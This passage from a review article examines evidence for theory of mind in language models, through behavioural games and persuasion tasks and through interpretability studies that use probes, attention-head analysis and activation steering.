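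The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. The first follows its own habits. The second predicts the player's habits and counters them. The third predicts that the player will counter its habits, and plays the move that beats that counter. Against each program, the player does best by thinking one step ahead.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. People's scores fell slightly as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose. Another fitted formula estimated how sophisticated a player took the opponent to be in each round. By this measure, GPT-5 was usually one step ahead of every opponent, while people were consistently one step ahead of only the simplest.

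These results are stronger evidence that GPT-5 plays well than that it does so by modelling the opponent's thoughts. The analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which the formula gave no clear estimate. Being one step ahead more often was not associated with significantly higher earnings, either among people or among runs of GPT-5. GPT-5 could also see a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had no record and three seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison fairer.

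### Choosing the same word

Players in those games can learn from earlier rounds. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a one-round game in which two players have to pick the same word from a list without communicating. They need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. In one example, one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The right choice depends on what each player knows.

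| What the players know | The word both should choose |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle |

When both players know each other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. When only the tailor knows, the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, so the tailor should choose the surgeon's word. When neither knows, each should avoid words that depend on a profession. Both players learn from the prompt which situation they are in.

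Fourteen models each played 90 games against copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) settled on the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations, whatever the prompt. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the others, open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, reached the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games when one player was ignorant. When neither player knew, these models almost always failed without that instruction, and with it they usually succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games.

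The expected word for the third situation is debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches", and a surgeon might reason the same way from "fabric". But that reasoning explains few of the failures, because in most of them at least one player chose the word for its own profession. In many cases, a model's written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly but the model still chose the wrong word, showing literal but not functional theory of mind.

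We should also be somewhat cautious about Gemini's success. The test used only ten sets of professions and words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, so the associations between professions and words were its own. Its partner was also a copy of itself, which is unusually easy to anticipate. The researchers have not yet tested people, so we don't know how often two strangers would agree.

### Persuading a listener

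To persuade someone by argument, it helps to know what they already believe and care about. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which a persuader must find this out. The listener chooses among three policy proposals, for example on the regulation of AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, which makes nine effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener knows only five. The listener at first prefers one proposal, and the persuader wants them to choose a different one.

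Of the nine facts, two together will win the listener over, two others will spoil the attempt, and five make no difference. Revealing everything therefore fails. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{win}) = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The part before the brackets is the probability of never revealing a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the probability of revealing both helpful facts, given that no harmful one is revealed. The result is highest, at about 7.5%, when *n* = 6.

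In the first experiment, the listener was a program with fixed values. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. The persuader could see the program's information and values in some games and had to ask about them in others. In the second experiment, people played the listener using values the researchers assigned them. In the third, the listeners were people with their own opinions. The persuaders were either people or OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (2025).

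| Listener | Listener's knowledge and values | Success of o3 | Success of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person in a role | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person in a role | shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own views | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own views | shown | 94% | 54% |

When the program's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). When it could see what the program knew and wanted, it did far better than people. It could work out which facts would persuade the program, but it didn't find out enough about the program first.

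Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning with a theory of mind. They also say that it may have had trouble with long plans or with keeping track of what it had learned, or may have been poorly suited to such an unhelpful partner. People scored only 22% when everything was visible, which is a reason to take these alternatives seriously. The task also involves a fair amount of calculation, so a low score alone doesn't show an inability to reason about beliefs.

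o3 persuaded human listeners at least as well as people did. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. In the second experiment, when it had to find out the listener's knowledge and values for itself, it asked only 0.4 questions per game. The researchers calculated that the program would have been persuaded in only 2% of the same conversations, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

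The human listeners hardly ever made a worse choice than the program would have, so they were not simply gullible. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program stayed with its first choice, while people could do the persuader a favour without losing anything. People also volunteered what they wanted. Persuaders must also have used other methods. In one conversation, o3 tried to change what the listener valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. Success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind, whether the persuader is human or o3.

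### Arranging what people see

One can also change someone's beliefs without speaking, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) turns the story of Sally and Anne into a task of this kind. The model receives a list of goals and moves people and objects between rooms until all the goals hold. For example, Olivia must be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, but she must believe that the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to bring both to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Some goals concern what one person believes about another's beliefs.

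Six models and 40 people attempted 600 such tasks, 440 of which required a false belief. For comparison, the models also read stories in which the goals were already met and answered questions about them. The table covers the false-belief tasks and leaves out two small models from 2024 that almost never produced the required beliefs.

| | Answered every question | Produced every belief |
|---|---|---|
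| GPT-5 (2025) | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | – | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Three of the four models were much better at answering questions than at acting, and the best at answering was the worst at acting. Ranking the models by their answers would almost reverse their ranking by actions. GPT-5, the fourth model, did about equally well at both, but not on the same tasks. In 74 tasks it produced the beliefs but failed the questions, and in 62 it answered the questions but failed to produce the beliefs.

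GPT-5's lead over people is hard to interpret because people used a click-and-drag display and the models used text commands. The setting is also simpler than real life, because characters go wherever the player sends them, notice everything in the room and infer nothing else. As with FANToM, an accurate record of who was present for each event helps a great deal. But using that record to plan several moves ahead is harder than looking something up in it, which may be why the other three models did worse when they had to act.

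GPT-5 did well here, but in SimpleToM it correctly predicted the behaviour of people like Mary only 64.4% of the time. One likely reason is that these goals state which beliefs matter, whereas nothing in the story about the crisps draws attention to what Mary knows. Reminding models of a character's ignorance helped in SimpleToM, and telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to consider the other player's knowledge helped in the word game. Users who ask a chatbot for help with an email to a colleague seldom remind it to consider what the colleague knows.

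### Attributing beliefs or learning patterns

The small program that kept a table of winning moves beat nearly every language model at rock-paper-scissors, even though it has no representation of anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept that playing well doesn't require an explicit model of the other player. They think theory of mind should be defined by the problem it solves rather than the method used, and point out that learning methods with and without such a model can produce the same behaviour.

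This is true of what the methods can eventually do, but they may need different amounts of experience. The table program has to lose or tie a few rounds before it learns what works against a new opponent, whereas a person who hears that the opponent always plays rock can win the first round. A more informative test of how a chatbot will treat a stranger is whether a single new fact about what the stranger knows changes its behaviour in the right way.

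Moore and colleagues care how a model succeeds, so they contrast two kinds of theory of mind. An associative one links visible cues to likely behaviour, while a causal one treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour that one can change. They think o3 has only the associative kind. Its 65% success rate when the program's likes and dislikes appeared on the screen doesn't settle this. To succeed, o3 had to reveal facts that would change the program's preference and hold back others. It could have done so by planning how to change the program's mind, or just by adding up how much each proposal offered.

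People use shortcuts too. Human persuaders asked the program 6.1 questions per game when its simulated mental states were hidden, but asked human listeners fewer than two. If Moore and colleagues had run only the experiments with human listeners, they would have found little evidence that people plan around a listener's beliefs. A task can show whether persuaders are able to do more than use shortcuts only if the shortcuts fail.

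The word game comes close to this because the words stay the same while the players' knowledge changes, so a model can't succeed throughout by always giving the same answer to the same list. It could still succeed with a rule such as "if the other player doesn't know who you are, choose their word". That would be harder if a player held a false belief, which Rocca and colleagues say their game does not yet cover. Suppose the list contains both "knife" and "stitches", and the surgeon wrongly believes that the tailor is a butcher and that both players know each other's professions. A tailor who knows about the mistake should choose "knife", even though "stitches" fits their actual professions.

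## Evidence from inside the model

A model that chose "knife" for the misinformed surgeon might have represented the surgeon's mistaken belief, or followed some rule that happens to give the same word. Block's argument implies that the answer alone can't settle this, because the process that produced it matters too. Researchers can examine that process in open-weight models by recording the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the reply, then changing some of them to see whether the reply changes.

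### Activations, attention heads and probes

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Dozens of layers adjust these numbers in turn, and their values at a given layer are the token's activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many of them. A head computes a query, *q*, at the current token and a key, *k*, at every earlier token, and gives each earlier token *s* the weight

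$$\alpha_s \propto \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *q* · *k* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and *d* is the number of entries. If there are two earlier tokens, with fractions of 4 and 1, their weights are 95% and 5%. The head then copies information from the two tokens in those proportions. Researchers at first treated maps of these weights as explanations of a model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how critics showed that a large weight does not prove that a token mattered.

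A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to read whether Noor, a barista in a story, believes that a pitcher contains oat milk. The researcher records an activation *x* for each of many labelled stories, then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

close to 1 when she believes it and close to 0 when she doesn't. If activations had only two entries, with *x* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, then *w* · *x* + *b* would be 1.5 and *p* would be 0.82.

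A probe's accuracy means little without baselines. With thousands of numbers per story and only a few hundred stories, a probe can fit even random labels. Researchers therefore test it on new stories and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to estimate chance accuracy. If the new stories share words with the old ones, the probe may only be detecting those words, so researchers also compare it with a classifier that just counts words.

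A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. The model's activations clearly showed whether the inner step was addition or subtraction, but pushing them towards the other operation did not make the model perform it.

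Researchers can intervene by setting a head's output to zero (ablation), replacing an activation with one from another prompt (patching), or adding a multiple of some direction to an activation (steering). In the example with two entries, adding *w* to *x* raises *p* from 0.82 to 0.98. Adding *w* necessarily raises *p* because *w* is the direction the probe measures, so the informative result is whether the model's reply changes.

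Results from ablation and similar damage can mislead too. PsyPost's *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* describes how disturbing a few of a model's parameters impaired its social reasoning. But the model's attention also shifted to irrelevant parts of the text, such as punctuation, and its general comprehension got worse. The result therefore doesn't show that those parameters specialise in theory of mind.

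### Separate traces of the belief and the facts

In a story from an early study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in front of her or while she is busy. After each story, the researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could tell whether it was true. Most did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

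They then steered the most informative heads in the direction that indicated a statement was false but the character believed it. The table shows the effect on questions about characters' beliefs for Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat (2023). The last column gives the share of stories for which the model was right both in the version where the character sees the change and in the version where she doesn't.

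| Model and intervention | False beliefs | True beliefs | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 49% | 72% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Steering made Mistral better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek's score for both versions hardly changed, so steering seems mainly to have made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken. Steering with Mistral's belief direction also helped on a related task, raising the model's score on false beliefs from 30% to 40% when the questions were about what a character would do.

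These results were early evidence that a model can represent what a character believes separately from the facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found similar heads in models that also take video, using animations in which a closed door blocks a character's view. In later work, van Duijn and colleagues found that representations of beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning. They also found that the representation of another person's belief can change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while that of the facts stays fairly stable.

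### Looking up who saw what

Probes can show where a belief is readable without explaining how the model worked it out. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (all 2024). In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. In the prompt, the researchers also told the model that characters know only what they have done or seen, and to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

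Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers' account has four steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and coffee all get the mark "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink.
3. The question supplies the marks for Carla and the cup again. Attention heads match them with the stored copies and retrieve the mark "second drink".
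4. Other heads use that mark to find the word "coffee" and bring it to the final token.

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. It works much like a cloakroom ticket, with one half left on the coat and the other used to find it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the marks appear at the names and containers in layers 20 to 34, and the drink's identity reaches the final token between layers 52 and 56.

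The best evidence for this account is a swap that produces an answer that is wrong for both stories. In a second story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activation already held that word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the activation held only the mark "first drink" at that stage, and the first drink in the original story is beer. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories. If the model had associated Carla with coffee, or if the swap had carried over the word "tea", the answer would not have been "beer".

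Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. The model should then answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another mark at the sentence about who can observe whom, and uses it between layers 24 and 31 to retrieve something about Carla. In those layers, patching only the sentence or only the question had no effect, but patching both did, as we would expect if two copies of the mark have to match. The researchers suspect that the model retrieves Carla's own mark, but they have not established this.

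The stories leave out much of what makes false-belief tasks hard. They state outright who can see what, and no character is mistaken, since each either knows what a container holds or doesn't know. The researchers also analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, so their account may not explain its errors. When they added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models could consistently answer questions about who had observed whom.

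Asserted beliefs are simpler, because the text supplies their content. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that activity at the colour word holds the colour, and activity at the end of the question selects between Anna's belief and reality. When they copied the selecting activity from a prompt about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched from the real colour to the believed one, or the reverse, every time, and was never the other prompt's colour.

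The same study shows that information a probe can read may not control the answer in the way one might expect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word identified perfectly whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality. But in the models tested, the part of the activity at that word that controlled the answer had nearly the same effect on both kinds of question. An investigator who relied on the probe would have looked for the selection in the wrong place.

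### Beliefs and photographs

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, uses the similarity between outdated beliefs and outdated photographs to test what Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct does in false-belief tasks. If someone photographs John's cat in the basket and Mark then moves the cat to the box, the photograph is out of date in much the same way as John's belief that the cat is in the basket. The prompts varied what a person believed, what was true and which answer was correct.

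A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation, either a belief or a photograph, still matched the current state of the world. Interventions showed that these heads affected the answer in both cases, although a photograph has no point of view. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may detect disagreement between any representation and reality, and that it neither recites memorised stories nor uses a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

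Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a similar overlap in Qwen2.5-3B (2024), Pythia-2.8b (2023) and Falcon3-3B (2024). A flower can be red in reality but purple in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical. The researchers identified the activity that selected the right colour in one such context, then intervened on the same part of the activation in the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random choice and 1 is the effect in the original context, the average effect was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3.

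A general mechanism of this kind could still be part of a theory of mind. Following John's belief requires keeping an outdated state apart from the current one, and a system that can do this for paintings and photographs is less likely to depend on the plot of the Sally and Anne story. But a belief, unlike a photograph, also causes actions. If John wants to play with the cat, his belief sends him to the basket. To attribute a belief to John rather than just keep an outdated record, a model would need to connect that record with what he wants and does.

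Another experiment in the companion study suggests that this connection can't be taken for granted. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. Changing one part of the model's activation always changed the colour it reported but never the person it chose. A different part controlled the choice. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, and the experiment tested plain facts, not beliefs. Still, the result offers one possible reason why a model with good literal theory of mind might have poor functional theory of mind.

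### Whether the sender wants recognition or criticism

The characters in these stories are fictional. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) instead looked for a representation of what the person writing to the model wants. Each message ends with the sender sharing something they have made, as in "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The preceding sentence suggests what the sender wants. In one version, the sender rarely shares their work but is proud of this piece. In the other, the sender asks for bluntness and would rather hear about the flaws before publishing.

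Each of the 60 objects appeared in both versions, and each wish had eight differently worded cues. Kwon recorded the activation of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (2024) just before it began to reply. The probe was trained on seven pairs of cues and tested on messages with the eighth, so it couldn't rely on having seen the same cue. A classifier that counted words scored 48%, about chance. The probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. With shuffled labels, the highest score at any of these layers was 61%.

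A probe also reached 100% in five other models and 99% in the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, as we would expect if estimating what a writer wants helps a model predict text. Word counts are a weak baseline, however, because they don't capture the similarity between "flaws" and "criticism". A classifier that used similarities in word meaning could probably do better without working out what anybody wants. The cues also come close to stating the wish, so the probe's success may show only that the model understood a sentence about wanting criticism.

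Kwon therefore tried less direct cues, such as saying that the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. Probes scored 87% to 95% across the six models, compared with 65% for word counts. Since the birthday cue is also warmer, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests the probes detect more than warmth, though the evidence is much weaker than the perfect scores with explicit cues.

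The models did not always act on this information. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 65% of its default replies. Kwon then steered the model towards recognition at layer 30, using the weights of a probe trained there, and the figure rose to 98%. The table gives the results for all six models, based on 60 messages each.

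| Model | Default reply | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (2024) | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models show a clear gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does. The others already followed the wish most of the time, and their small gains could be due to chance. Kwon found no simple relation between size and default performance, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral did better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

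An automatic check for phrases that offer feedback produced these scores. To test it, Kwon and two other people labelled 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. By majority vote, recognition rose from 71% to 100% with steering, so the improvement doesn't depend on the automatic check. An explicit instruction in the prompt worked almost as well as steering and raised Qwen2.5-3B's score to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

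Kwon describes the sender's intent as "discarded" in the models with a gap, which is too strong. By default, Qwen2.5-3B gave unwanted feedback to 35% of people who wanted recognition, while the models gave feedback to 63% to 80% of those who asked for criticism. So the wish already influenced the replies, though not enough. Offering feedback to someone proud of what they made isn't always a misreading either, and Kwon accepts that honouring the wish completely may not always be best.

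The intervention may also have suppressed feedback in general. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one of the two smaller Qwen models and from 80% to 12% in the other. It fell less in Llama-3.1-8B, from 68% to 42%. Kwon answers that the steering direction is almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. For the Qwen models, the drop in requested feedback seems more important than the angle.

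Random directions of the same strength generally had smaller effects, but the margin was narrow. In a test on 24 messages, steering Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback in 14 more replies than steering it towards recognition. The largest difference produced by any of 48 random directions was 13. The effect also wore off as replies got longer. When Kwon allowed about 100 tokens instead of 45, the number of replies with feedback after steering towards recognition rose from 3 to 17 out of 24. The 98% figure comes from replies of at most 40 tokens, so it covers little more than the start of a reply.

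The study has one author, and its steering experiments use open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The contrast is also narrow. Kwon tried a different one, between people who want support with a difficulty and people who want help solving it. Probes could identify which one a person wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for word counts. But in the two models Kwon steered, the learned direction changed the replies no more than random directions did. The evidence that models represent a sender's wish is therefore broader than the evidence that this representation controls their replies.

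### From one story format to a general mechanism

These findings count against the idea that the models only recite stored answers. Prakash and colleagues could change the names, containers and drinks and still predict what a swap would do. They could not have done this if the model had stored a separate answer for every story. This satisfies much of what Block asked for, at least for these simple stories.

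Computation-matching also requires the model to work as people do. None of these studies compared a model's internal steps with a person's. People may also remember who filled which container and retrieve it when asked, but that similarity is too loose to establish a match. The studies also cover only part of theory of mind. Steele and colleagues say that their prompts don't test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues gave their characters no desires.

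To show that a mechanism is general, researchers would have to transfer it between quite different situations. Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a part of a model: removing it impairs performance, a probe can read relevant information from it, restoring it repairs the damage, and copying its activity into another prompt transfers the computation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, there was evidence of the first three kinds for attention heads involved in calculating with clock times. But copying their activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the score of the addition answer no more than copying it from another subtraction problem did, so the copying had transferred something about the prompt rather than the operation.

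A similar test for beliefs could start with the activity inside the model that differs depending on whether John missed the cat's move or saw it. Researchers would copy the activity from the story in which he missed it into a story about a colleague who has heard that a meeting changed rooms. If the activity represents missing a change in general, the model should now answer that the colleague expects the old room, without mentioning the cat or the basket. Copying activity from the story in which John saw the move should not have this effect.

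The evidence on such transfer is mixed. Steele and colleagues moved the selection of beliefs between objects and colours, but mostly in sentences of similar form. In preliminary tests on stories like Noor's, which do include false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks at similar layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But the model stored the marks in different parts of its activations than it did for Bob and Carla. It may have learned one procedure that it implements separately for each format, or several procedures that happen to look alike.

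A general mechanism should also explain mistakes. If researchers made Bob's bottle transparent and the model still answered that Carla didn't know what was in it, they could check whether the model had failed to represent what she could see or had represented it without using it. Each failure might call for a different remedy. In Kwon's three models with a gap, it seems more likely that the models represented the wish without using it, since probes could decode it perfectly.

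Mechanisms found in direct answers may not carry over to models that reason in writing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes an experiment with Gemma-4-26B (2026) on a visual task about relations between objects. Disabling three attention heads reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The same could be true of beliefs, which Zhu, Prakash, Kwon and their colleagues all studied in models that answered directly.
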